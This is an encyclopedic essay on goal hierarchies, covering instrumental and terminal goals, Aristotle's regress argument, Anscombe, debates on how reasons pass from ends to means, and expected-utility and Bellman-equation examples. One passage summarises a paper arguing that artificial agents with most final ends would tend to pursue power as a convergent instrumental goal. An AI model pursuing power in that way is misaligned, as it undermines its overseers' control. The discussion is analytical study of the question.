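# Goal hierarchies in people and artificial agents

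## Chains of means and ends

A goal hierarchy is the network of an agent's goals, ordered by which goal serves which. Philosophers have written about this ordering since Aristotle, who used it to ask what a good life is. Psychologists study how people plan with it, and machine learning researchers build it into programs that carry out long tasks. Much of the interest is in failures such as goal fixation, in which an agent keeps pursuing a small goal after it has stopped serving the larger one.

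A woman waiting in a railway station late at night has a bag between her feet, with its strap looped round one ankle. She uses the strap to guard the bag, and she guards the bag so that she knows where her passport, her keys and her bedtime tablets are. She wants to know where they are so that she is safe, which in a strange city means roughly that she can prove who she is, get indoors and stay well. Asking why she guards the bag moves one step up this chain, to knowing where her things are, and asking how she guards it moves one step down, to her feet and the strap.

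She usually has a definite reason that answers "Why?", but she could have picked a different method in answer to "How?", such as a locker or a money belt.

### Goals and the words for them

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent, whether a person, an organisation or a computer program, is disposed to bring about or maintain. The woman in the station has a goal of the second kind, because she wants the bag to stay where it is. The word "disposed" allows for goals that are never explicitly stated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on what it means to control AI, recognises such goals and includes those that observers can only infer from behaviour.

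A goal is also more than a wish. The philosopher Karin Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, likens goals to intentions because both commit the agent and narrow what she considers next. Someone whose goal is to submit a paper on Thursday stops deliberating about a week of climbing in the mountains. Desires don't commit the agent in this way. It makes sense to say "I desire to visit the city hall tonight, but I won't", but normally not if "desire" is replaced with "intend".

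An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it expects the goal to help achieve another. A terminal goal, which philosophers also call a "final end", is one that it pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is an instrumental goal that comes from dividing a larger goal into parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), gives the example of wanting to drink milk, for which you need to drive to the store, for which you need to be inside the car, for which you need to open its door. He uses "subgoal" and "instrumental goal" as synonyms, and the difference often doesn't matter. But a person who saves money for whatever may come up has an instrumental goal that isn't a subgoal, because it didn't come from dividing a particular goal into parts.

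Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a person wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she chose them because she enjoys them more, she would like to have them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, an assistant that understood this would look for healthier ice cream.

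How far off a goal is doesn't determine why the agent pursues it. A proximate goal (psychologists say "proximal") is close to present action, in time or in the chain of reasons. A distal goal is further away, and usually later and more abstract. In the station example, the proximate goal, the strap, is instrumental, and the more distal one, safety, is perhaps terminal, but other combinations are common. The pleasure of a meal is a proximate goal for someone enjoying it now, and it is also terminal if she wants it for its own sake. For a thirty-year-old saving for a pension, the goal is decades away but still instrumental, because the pension is there to pay for care.

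Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes the two kinds of preference by how an agent derives them. A preference is terminal when the agent derives it "locally", by looking at the event itself, as with the pleasure of eating chocolate. It is instrumental when she derives it from what she believes will follow from the event. An event forty years away can therefore have either kind of value.

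Biologists use "proximate" in a different sense. The proximate causes of a trait are the mechanisms that produce it in the living animal, and its ultimate causes lie in the evolutionary history that made the trait common. The proximate explanation for a songbird's migration is that shortening days set off hormonal changes that prepare it to fly south. The ultimate explanation is that birds that left before winter raised more young than birds that stayed. Neither kind of cause has to be anyone's goal. The bird is not trying to reach a hormone level or leave more descendants, and natural selection is not trying to do anything. Similarly, a taste for sugar may have spread among people because sugar fed their ancestors, but a child who reaches for a sweet is only trying to get the sweet.

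### Aristotle's crafts and Anscombe's pump

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle starts with the crafts, each of which has its own end. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a vessel, and strategy at victory. He places bridle-making under riding, and riding, along with every other military action, under strategy. The end of a master art ranks above the ends of the arts under it, because people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher. He puts politics above strategy because it settles which sciences a state should study and how far each citizen should learn them.

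This chain runs through several people, which is odd if we are interested in the goals of a single agent. The bridle-maker may care only about his fee, but the bridle is still a means to victory.

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, found the same sort of order within one man's action. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, and pumps the water to replenish a house's supply. The water is poisoned, and he means to poison the people who live there. Moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing the supply and poisoning the residents are four true descriptions of one action. Anscombe called this arrangement an A–D order. Each description after the first gives an intention in the action as previously described, and the last gives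 an intention in the action under any of the earlier descriptions. The "Why?" questions can often continue to future aims, such as whatever the man hopes to gain from the deaths (*Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*).

The pump example also shows that a goal can be further up the chain without being later in time. Replenishing the supply is two steps above moving the arm, but both happen at the same time.

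Anscombe gave a test for whether an agent sees one thing as a means to another. Someone is doing P in order that Q only if he would treat admitting "But if P, Q won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. For example, somebody might remind the woman in the station that she left her passport, keys and tablets at the hotel, so guarding the bag won't help her know where they are. If she agrees and still keeps hold of the bag, she is no longer doing so in order to know where those things are, but for another reason or only out of habit.

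An agent can foresee a consequence of an action without that consequence being one of the agent's means or ends. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this is not the kind of answer to "Why?" that she used to define intentional action. The poisoning therefore seems to be something he does knowingly but not as one of his goals. She also asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so, and the doubt seems fair because the man's answer is so convenient for him.

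The chain doesn't have to match a train of thought either. The woman may have looped the strap round her ankle while reading the departures board. Anscombe thought it absurd to treat a full statement of practical reasoning as a report of what goes on in someone's head. She wanted to describe an order among reasons. On this view, an agent could have goals without ever putting a reason into words. The chain is also then a claim about what the agent would do or accept if circumstances changed, which is harder to check than what the agent says.

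### Causes and parts

A goal can serve another by causing it or by being part of it. Someone who wants to play a round of golf drives to the course and then plays the first hole, both for the sake of the round. The drive is a causal means. It ends before the round begins, and she could skip it if she lived beside the course. Playing the first hole is a constitutive means because it is part of the round, and she cannot play all eighteen holes without it.

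Whether a means is part of its end or a cause of it can depend on how one states the end. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a blog post on instrumental rationality, gives the example of a cook who makes batter in order to make a cake. Making the batter is part of the larger action of making the cake, but it is a cause of the finished cake. Aristotle provides a basis for this distinction on the first page of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he separates ends that are activities from ends that are products apart from the activities.

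The distinction helps explain how a goal can seem both instrumental and terminal. Aristotle holds that people choose some things both for their own sake and for the sake of *eudaimonia*, which Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, glosses as something like "the best possible life". If that life were a product, as a ship is, the activities leading to it would look like mere tools. On Ackrill's reading, it consists of activities that are ends in themselves, so people can do them for the sake of that life and also for the sake of the activities themselves. Whether or not this reading is right about Aristotle, it fits the golfer, who can enjoy the seventh hole for itself while playing it as part of the round. A causal means can also be an end in itself, though for a different reason. A man may cycle to work to get there and also love cycling.

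Goals are often so vague that somebody has to decide what their parts are before anyone can list them. Edvardsson Björnberg says a subgoal "operationalizes" a larger goal when it adds information about what would count as achieving that goal or how to pursue it. For example, the United Nations' goal of improving maternal health had a subgoal of cutting the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters, which partly defined "improving." A goal of gender equality in working life had a subgoal that all firms with more than ten employees should have an equality plan by 2010, which specified a method. She argues that subgoals often help to constitute the larger goal in this way, and that the standard account, in which people fix their ends and then select means, fits practice poorly.

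### Why the chain is really a network

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes how AI agents handle complex goals by arranging them in layers, with abstract goals at the top, more specific subgoals in the middle and executable actions at the bottom. One goal at the top breaks into several below it, and a lower goal can also serve several above it. The woman's bag holds a camera that her sister lent her, so guarding it keeps a promise as well as keeping her safe. She is also safer because she has checked the time of the last train and a friend knows where she is.

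So one goal can have several means and one act can serve several ends, which a ladder can't represent. If the strap breaks, she can put the bag in a locker instead. If her sister takes the camera back, guarding the bag still makes sense for the sake of the passport. Philosophers call choosing well among the available means instrumental rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes it as adopting suitable means to one's ends.

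Different people can also give an artificial agent different ends. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, treats advanced AI systems as artefacts in Aristotle's sense. A bed, for example, is for sleeping on because people impose that end on it, and the wood has no tendency of its own toward it. An AI system has many levels. Hardware is the material for trained models, and models are the material for the services that companies deploy. People can impose different ends at each level, and these ends may align, conflict or partly overlap. However, Fourie's ends are functions that makers and users give to a thing, and a system's function can differ from what it is disposed to bring about.

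One goal supports another when achieving it makes the other easier to achieve, whether or not anyone planned it that way. A means is only one kind of support. In an example from Edvardsson Björnberg, a government draws up action programmes for endangered species as a means of protecting the biological diversity of the North Sea. The programmes turn out to require specialist marine biologists, so they also help to lower unemployment among professionals, which is another of the government's goals. They support that goal without being a means to it, since nobody adopted them for that purpose.

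She considers putting support in terms of probability. If achieving A supports achieving B, then

p(B | A) > p(B),

that is, B is more likely given A than it was to begin with. This would allow for degrees of support, but it has a known difficulty: an event can cause another while making it less likely, by crowding out a better cause. A traveller who boards a slow bus to the airport may catch her flight because of the bus, although boarding it lowered her chances, since the train she gave up was more reliable.

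Two goals conflict when pursuing one makes the other harder or impossible to achieve. Occasionally the goals are logically incompatible, such as drinking ten glasses of water a day and abstaining from H2O. People rarely adopt such a pair, but organisations are worse at avoiding them. In premises where people handle food, Sweden's food agency wanted to lower the temperature from 8 °C to 4 °C for hygiene, while the country's work environment agency wanted to raise it to 12 °C for the workers' health.

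Most conflicts between goals depend on circumstances. Buying an expensive couch conflicts with paying the rent when money is short. Being a cardinal conflicts with being married because the Roman Catholic Church forbids it. Being drunk all day conflicts with becoming a skilful violinist because of how human bodies work. Some of these conflicts allow a compromise. A council can spend a little less on playgrounds and more on care for the old, but if it can afford only a football field or an ice rink, it gains nothing by building half of each.

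A diagram that connected every pair of related goals would still omit relationships that involve three or more goals. Two goals can help a third together when neither helps it alone. Three goals can also conflict even though any two of them are compatible. For example, someone with two free evenings a week may have time for any two of three weekly evening classes, but not for all three.

### Utility, reward and policy

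Decision theory and machine learning describe much of this with numbers. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, reward is the number an agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each state. Marklund and colleagues write it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, which allows the agent to act at random.

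Reward differs from the value of a state, which is the total reward or utility the agent can expect from that state onwards. Sitting in a cold station with a strap round one's ankle has little reward but high value. Treating such a state as good in itself because good things usually follow from it confuses reward with value.

Utility can also be used to define goals that serve as means to many others in the network. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function choosing between two actions, each of which leads to a different set of later choices. The paper calls a ranking of these sets a weakly convergent instrumental goal if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the action leading to the higher-ranked set as the other action. The goal is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that action,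 and absolutely convergent if it is almost certain to. Informally, these are goals that agents with most final ends would have some reason to pursue, and power is the usual candidate.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to an assumption behind many arguments about such goals, that one overriding goal determines all of an agent's instrumental ones. According to the paper, evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, and a truly intelligent artificial agent would have to be similarly flexible. The claim about humans fits the example of the woman in the station, who guards one bag for her own safety and for her sister's sake and need not have a common measure for the two. A decision theorist could reply that if her preferences are consistent enough, one utility function will represent them whether or not she has any such measure in mind.

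## How a means gets its value from an end

An agent that maximizes expected utility cares about outcomes, and nobody values a strap round an ankle as an outcome. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) offers an account of how the strap gets its value by describing a very simple decision system and then adding what it lacks.

### A decision system with four parts

In the example, someone's sister has pneumonia, and he has to decide whether to give her penicillin. The system needs a list of outcomes (she lives, she dies) and a list of actions (give the penicillin, don't give it). A utility function assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. A conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome for each action: she lives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't. The expected utility of an action A is

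EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O.

For the two actions this comes to

EU(give penicillin) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

EU(don't give it) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3

and the system picks the action with the higher number.

Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions. Yudkowsky insists on this distinction even though both are numbers, just as wind speed and temperature are different things despite both being measured in numbers. He imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the way of a truck. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. But this only means that the choice had the highest expected utility for her, and that utility could come simply from her son living, not from her own happiness.

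Penicillin has no utility in this system, because the utility function covers only the sister's life and death. The system also includes nothing between the injection and the recovery. Similarly, if someone throws a rock to knock an apple off a branch, the system includes the throw as the action and the apple on the ground as the outcome, but not the rock's flight. Yudkowsky concludes that instrumental values have vanished from the system.

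This flattening removes one puzzle. If the sister's survival would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her brother would not save her, so even the value of her life can seem to depend on what follows. In the simple system, "she recovers and then the Earth disappears" is just another outcome with its own utility.

The simple system needs a huge amount of computation to handle plans with several steps, because it has to treat every possible sequence of steps as a separate action. With ten choices at each of six steps, there are a million sequences. A human planner rejects all the plans that begin with injuring herself as a group, but the system has to evaluate them one by one because it doesn't represent their shared first step.

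### Events that cause other events

Instrumental values come back once the model allows events to cause other events. Suppose a state B tends to lead to C, however the agent brought B about. An agent that wants C can then look for a suitable B, and then for an action that leads to B, without going through every sequence of actions. B now has instrumental value, whether the agent wants C for its own sake or as a step toward something else.

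Yudkowsky regards this kind of value as purely an aid to computing plans, and thinks an agent should discard it wherever the regularity behind it fails. For example, being inside your car normally leads to being at the supermarket, but nobody would rip the door off with a steam shovel to get in just because being in the car is usually useful. A shopper who hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate no longer has a reason to drive there, so she takes her car keys back out of her pocket.

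Instrumental value also changes with beliefs. If the brother came to think that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would want to keep it away from his sister, although his utility function would be the same. Two people who quarrel over gun laws may both want less crime and disagree only about which laws reduce it.

Instrumental value isn't a fiction, though, because a full causal model specifies how much being in the car raises the chance of getting chocolate. The shortcut is to calculate that number once and keep using it without rechecking it.

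### Reward and value in the Bellman equation

Many reinforcement learning programs store numbers of just this kind, as the values of states. The Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects the value of each state with the values of the states that may come next:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. R is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. So a state's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible actions and next states.

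A state with no reward can therefore have a high value. Suppose a program walks through two rooms. It gets no reward for moving from the first room to the second and a reward of 10 for leaving the second, which ends the walk. With γ at 0.9, the second room has a value of 10 and the first has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the programmer removes the reward of 10, both values fall to zero.

The equation assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This formalizes the condition that B leads to C however the agent reached B. The steam shovel example violates the condition if the state is just "in the car". A finer description that separates cars with doors from cars without them would fix this. But finer descriptions increase the number of states, so an agent with limited memory will store some wrong values.

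### What it is worth to lock the bag

The following is a constructed example with made-up numbers. Suppose that the woman in the station carries a medicine in her bag, and that there is a 0.1 chance that she will need it urgently before morning. If she does, she stays safe with probability 0.95 if she knows where it is and 0.55 if she doesn't. If she doesn't need it, she is safe either way. Staying safe has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0. Then

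V(she knows where it is) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995

V(she doesn't know) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.955

The state of knowing has a value of 0.995, but she would have most of that value without knowing, since she probably won't need the medicine. Knowing is therefore worth only the difference, 0.04.

She can lock the bag to her seat, which raises the chance that she will know where the medicine is from 0.6 to 0.9:

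EU(lock) = 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.955 = 0.991

EU(don't lock) = 0.6 × 0.995 + 0.4 × 0.955 = 0.979

So locking is worth 0.012. A quicker way to calculate this is to multiply the extra chance of knowing, 0.3, by the value of knowing, 0.04.

If she has a tracking device that always shows her where the medicine is, she knows this for certain whether or not she locks the bag, so both options come to 0.995 and locking is worth nothing. Knowing where the medicine is, the goal that locking served, is still worth 0.04. If instead a doctor with the same medicine were sitting beside her and would keep her equally safe whether or not she could find her own supply, knowing would also be worth nothing, and so would the lock and the tracker.

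The lock and the tracker are also worth less together than the sum of their separate values. The tracker adds 0.016 without the lock but only 0.004 with it. The separate values add up to 0.028, but the real gain from having both is 0.016.

The problem in the steam shovel example can also occur here. If she locks the medicine inside the bag and drops the key down a drain, she knows where the medicine is but can't get at it. The stored figure of 0.04 doesn't apply, because it holds only if she can reach whatever she can find.

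### Counting the same safety twice

Adding up the values along the chain counts the same gain more than once. Locking the bag makes her safer, which is worth 0.012. It also makes her more likely to know where her medicine is, and 0.3 × 0.04 is another 0.012. But knowing is worth 0.04 only because it makes her safer, so the total of 0.024 counts one gain twice. If she also values a locked bag in its own right, at a further 0.012, she counts that gain three times.

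Double counting does harm when it inflates some options more than others. Suppose a pharmacist in the station offers to keep a spare dose for her, which raises her chance of staying safe by 0.015 without affecting what she knows about the bag. If she has time only for locking or for accepting the spare dose, she should accept the dose. But with double counting, locking scores 0.024 against 0.015, so she chooses locking. The mistake favours whichever option reaches the goal through the most steps she has given a value. Designers of learning programs risk the same mistake when they reward subgoals.

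A utility function should include a separate term for a means when the means also matters for its own sake. For example, if someone keeps track of her things for safety but also hates not knowing where they are, the function should count both her safety and her peace of mind.

### Whether a bad end gives anyone a reason

This arithmetic works for any utility function. Anscombe's man at the pump could give a utility of 1 to the deaths of the people in the house, and pumping would then get its value in the same way as the penicillin did. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether he has any reason to pump. Philosophers use "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of an action, which stronger considerations against the action can outweigh.

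If merely having an end gave people reasons to take the means, they could create reasons by an act of will, even for things they otherwise had no reason to do. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) makes this objection and describes a familiar alternative, on which reasons transmit from ends to means, so whatever counts in favour of the end also counts in favour of the means. Since nothing counts in favour of poisoning the household, on this view that end provides no reason for the pumping.

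The philosopher Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, calls his version of this idea the facilitative principle. When someone has an undefeated reason for an action, she has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would facilitate it. A plan can include preconditions as well as means in the ordinary sense, so a reason to go to Oxford can be a reason to get out of a chair. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, summarizes the view as saying that reasons to pursue an end are already reasons to do what would help attain it.

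The principle doesn't mention what the agent wants. Raz imagines Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. Feeding him is not one of her ends. She still has a reason to feed him, and it would be very strange to say that she had no reason to buy the food.

These reasons depend on circumstances, as the value of the lock did. Someone with a reason to visit her grandmother on Easter Island today has a reason to buy a plane ticket only if her grandmother is there and planes are flying. If the airlines are on strike, she still has a reason to visit but no reason to buy the ticket. A defeated reason to pursue an end also gives her no reason to take the means. If she has time for just one film and two are better choices than a third, she has no reason to buy a ticket for the third, even though it may be good.

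### Intending the end but not the means

If ends don't supply reasons, it is less obvious what is wrong with people who fail to pursue them. In another of Raz's examples, a woman has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is a good buy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent's attitudes are incoherent if she simultaneously intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. The belief has to be about intending the means. A dentist who plans to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments. She may also be sure that the extraction will hurt, but she needn't intend the pain, because the tooth will come out whether she does or not.

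Bad ends cause problems again when this becomes a claim about what people ought to do. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Under the rule "if you intend the end, you ought to intend the means", he ought to intend the killing. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the intention seems to produce its own justification. The usual solution is to apply the "ought" to the whole combination. The ruler ought to give up his intention to stay in power, change his belief, or intend the killing, so he can comply by doing the first.

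Raz thinks the repair doesn't work. If the ruler has a reason to either drop the end or take the means, taking the means is one way to do what he has reason to do. So he has a reason to take the means, perhaps a weak one, and he has it only because he adopted the end. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, denies that a reason to do something is always a reason for each way of doing it. Raz's inference resembles the fallacy of concluding that Y is necessary because X is true and, necessarily, Y is true whenever X is. In Broome's counterexample, someone has a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon and has a good lunch in front of her. Killing herself would also prevent the hunger, but Broome thinks she plainly has no reason to do that, not even a weak one.

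In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz responds by accepting that there may be such a reason. Strong reasons against an act don't show that there are no reasons for it. He suggests that mentioning a very weak reason sounds wrong because people who mention reasons usually have weighty ones in mind.

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, doubt this explanation. They imagine a president with a mild headache who can end it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that will kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Even if everyone agrees beforehand to count any reason, however weak, they find it highly counterintuitive that the headache gives him a reason to launch. People also mention hopelessly outweighed reasons without sounding odd, such as the reason to save one valuable painting when the alternative is to save a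 thousand. This seems a good reply to the point about how people talk, but it is weaker evidence that the reason doesn't exist, since it still relies on intuitions about an extreme case.

On Raz's account, the woman who won't make an offer for the car is functioning badly as an agent. A would-be murderer who never gets round to buying the poison has the same defect, though in his case it is fortunate. The defect isn't peculiar to means and ends, because chronic dithering can keep people from adopting ends they know they should adopt as well as from pursuing the ends they have. Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth because he thinks there is no separate kind of rationality for getting from ends to means.

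Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, agrees with much of this but not with the conclusion. He argues that if the same mistake occurs in both places, we could widen instrumental rationality to include failures to follow one's own advice about which ends to adopt. He also suspects that the ditherer may be failing to pursue an end after all, such as not wasting time. The disagreement now seems to be largely about terminology. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats the original article's objections as special cases of a broader worry about whether people have any reason to care about coherence.

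Schroeder (2005) goes too far in *Instrumental Mythology* when he reads Raz as claiming that no reasons are instrumental in a way that has anything to do with ends, because Raz does let worthwhile ends affect what reasons people have. When someone takes up stamp collecting, even though other hobbies would have been just as good, she gains a reason to buy a rare stamp. Raz suggests that her goal activates a conditional reason she had all along, roughly a reason to improve her collection if she is a collector. The man at the pump had no such conditional reason.

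Raz also doesn't think that people are irrational whenever they have an end but no intention about the means. Someone who plans to retire to the seaside in twenty years can leave the means for later. A smoker who believes he can only quit by stopping at once may still be working up his resolve, and Raz doesn't count him as irrational yet.

### How much of the reason reaches the means

If reasons pass from an end to its means, and then to the means to those means, they can support absurd acts. Kiesewetter and Gertken start with a reason to make a friend happy. Buying him a present is a means to that, stealing money from him is a means to buying the present, and killing him is a means to stealing the money. They propose that only final reasons, those that are not themselves instrumental, pass to means. Killing the friend isn't a means to making him happy, so the reason to make him happy gives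 no reason to kill him. The chain has the same fault as the steam shovel example, because a present makes a friend happy only if he is alive.

They would also weaken the principle for cases with several possible means. A reason for an end gives the agent a reason to take some means to it, but not a separate reason for each one. In the old story, a donkey starved between two equally good piles of hay. It had decisive reason to eat one or the other but no decisive reason to eat the left one in particular, though eating the left one would still have been a way of doing what it had reason to do.

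Even a necessary means may not inherit the full strength of the reason for its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in which Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book. He can't review it unless he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review, so it seems doubtful that he ought to accept. Benjamin Kiesewetter has defended the view that he should. He argues in part that otherwise the professor ought both to write the review and to turn down the commission, which is impossible. White (2016) replies in *Transmission Failures* that this defence relies on principles that can't be accepted without qualification, including the principle that it must be possible to do everything one ought to do.

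Probabilities offer a way to settle how much gets through. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, proposes that the weight of the reason for a means is

weight of the end × [P(end | this action) − P(end | the worst available action)],

where the worst action is the one that makes the end least likely. If accepting the commission raises the chance of a review from 0 to 0.05, the professor's reason to accept has a twentieth of the weight of his reason to write it. Bedke calculates every weight directly from the final end, so nothing builds up along the way, and he rules out treating an end as a means to itself because that would count its weight twice.

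If the safety of the woman in the station has a weight of 1 and her only options are to lock the bag or not, the formula gives locking a weight of 0.012, the same as before. Now suppose she could also abandon the bag on a bench, which would leave her with a 0.1 chance of knowing where the medicine is and an expected utility of 0.959. Locking now has a weight of 0.032, and keeping the bag without locking it has a weight of 0.020. The difference is still 0.012, so her choice between them doesn't change.

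Bedke admits to being conflicted about this dependence on the list of options. The list does make a difference in the president's case. If his options are the pill, the missile and putting up with the headache, launching the missile gets some weight from ending the pain, though the deaths far outweigh it. If his only options are the pill and the missile, launching gets no weight from ending the pain, because the pill would end it too.

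## Whether every chain stops at a terminal goal

Bedke calculates the weight of every means from a final end, and Yudkowsky's decision system requires outcomes that already have utilities. Bedke and Yudkowsky both assume there is a terminal goal to start from, and Aristotle argued that there has to be one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) presents a similar argument as a conversation. Someone asks you why it is good to help people in need, and you say that it is good for their needs to be met. If she asks why that is good, you might say that it gives them pleasure. If she keeps asking, you eventually have to say that something just is good, because otherwise nothing would explain why the things before it are good.

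### Aristotle's regress argument

Aristotle's own version, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is about what people choose. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose people choose every goal because of some other goal.
2. Then their choosing goes on without limit.
3. If it goes on without limit, their desire is empty and futile.
4. Their desire is not empty and futile.
5. So there is at least one goal that they don't choose because of another.

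Aristotle never states the claim that desire is not futile. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, reports that an earlier commentator, Michael Wedin, thought the claim implausible to anyone who isn't already virtuous. This doubt seems reasonable, since a trader could make money each year only to invest more the next, and never plan to spend any of it. His desire may well be futile, but he could still get up early and work hard. Aristotle's argument may show that the trader ought to want something for its own sake, but it doesn't show that he does.

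The conclusion also requires only one such goal. But if no chain can go on forever, every chain has to stop, so commentators usually credit Aristotle with the stronger claim that every purposive activity aims at something people want for itself. Such a goal can still serve a further one, as the golfer's seventh hole did.

### One stopping place or many

Every passenger on a train is going somewhere, but it doesn't follow that they are all going to the same place. Similarly, "every chain stops somewhere" doesn't entail "all chains stop at the same place". Let P(x, y) mean that an agent pursues x because of y, so that P(y, y) means she pursues y for its own sake. Then the two claims are

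every chain stops somewhere: ∀x ∃y [P(x, y) ∧ P(y, y)]

all chains stop at the same place: ∃y ∀x P(x, y)

When "for every x" comes before "there is a y", y can be different for each x, but in the reverse order a single y has to work for every x.

Suppose a woman in a station guards her bag both for her own safety and to keep a promise to her sister. If she would keep the promise even when it served no other goal, her chains end at two or more terminal goals.

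Many philosophers, including Anscombe and Ackrill, have accused Aristotle of wrongly inferring one claim from the other. Green points out in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that the critics disagree about which sentence contains the mistake, and that some readers deny Aristotle made it.

Vranas, one of Aristotle's defenders, reads him as relying on two separate assumptions, that there is a goal for which people pursue all the others and that there is a goal they don't pursue for any other. Together these entail that exactly one goal fits each description, and that it is the same goal. Suppose all other goals serve a goal *a*. Then only *a* can be the goal that serves no other. If all other goals also served a different goal *b*, then *a* would serve *b*, so every goal would serve another, which contradicts the second assumption.

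The proof is valid, but anyone who doubts that all chains stop at the same goal will reject its assumption that all goals serve one. Aristotle supports this assumption by ranking the crafts, with politics at the top. That ranking would be enough if every pursuit came under politics and politics had a single end. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* proposes a weaker reading, in which each branching tree of pursuits has one highest good but there may be several trees. So even if the regress argument works, it doesn't show that an agent has a single overriding goal.

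### Goals that serve each other

A chain with finitely many goals can also fail to stop if it forms a loop. If someone wants A for the sake of B, B for the sake of C, and C for the sake of A, then each of her three goals serves another. Vranas thinks Aristotle overlooked this possibility, and he lists seven commentators, including Aquinas, who arguably missed it too.

Wedin tries to rescue Aristotle's argument by counting a circle of goals as a chain that goes on without limit. Vranas objects that a goal someone wants for its own sake would then be unlimited too, because it would be a circle with one member, and Aristotle accepts such goals.

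Bernard Williams suggests that Aristotle assumed two further principles. The first is that if A serves B and B serves C, then A serves C. The second is that two different goals never serve each other. Together they rule out a circle, because A would serve C and so C couldn't serve A. But Vranas asks why anyone who accepts that a goal can serve itself should object to two goals that serve each other. One answer is that "for its own sake" only means that the person has no further goal in view, and doesn't describe a relation between a goal and itself. Vranas agrees that opponents of circles would do better to put it this way.

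Even if circles are possible, they might not move an agent to act. The Bellman equation offers a way to check. In a constructed example, a program can walk back and forth between room A and room B, with no reward for doing so and a discount factor of 0.9. Then

V(A) = 0.9 × V(B)

V(B) = 0.9 × V(A)

so V(A) = 0.81 × V(A), which is true only if V(A) is zero. Both rooms are worthless, and the program gains nothing by entering them.

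A mistaken starting value could still make the program pursue two rooms that have no reward. If it starts with a stored value of 10 for room A, it will calculate 9 for room B, then 8.1 for room A, and so on towards zero. Until the values get small, it will choose these rooms over another room with a modest but real reward. Without discounting, the equations only require the two values to be equal, so the stored value stays at 10.

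Now suppose the program gets a reward of 1 each time it enters room A. With the discount factor back at 0.9, the values settle at about 4.7 for room A and 5.3 for room B, so walking in circles is worthwhile. Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe argue that someone whose desires form a circle could get everything she desires and still gain nothing she really wants, since she wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that she may also want one member of the circle for its own sake, which is like having a reward in room A. This is probably the usual case. Someone playing a video game, for example, kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to get better at killing monsters, but he presumably does both because he enjoys the sense of achievement.

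### Valuing a thing for its connections

The common contrast between "intrinsic" and "instrumental" value mixes two distinctions that Korsgaard (1996) separates in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay that dates from 1983. Intrinsic and extrinsic goodness differ in whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from some other source. The distinction between final and instrumental goods is about whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means. Something people value for its own sake therefore need not have its value regardless of everything else.

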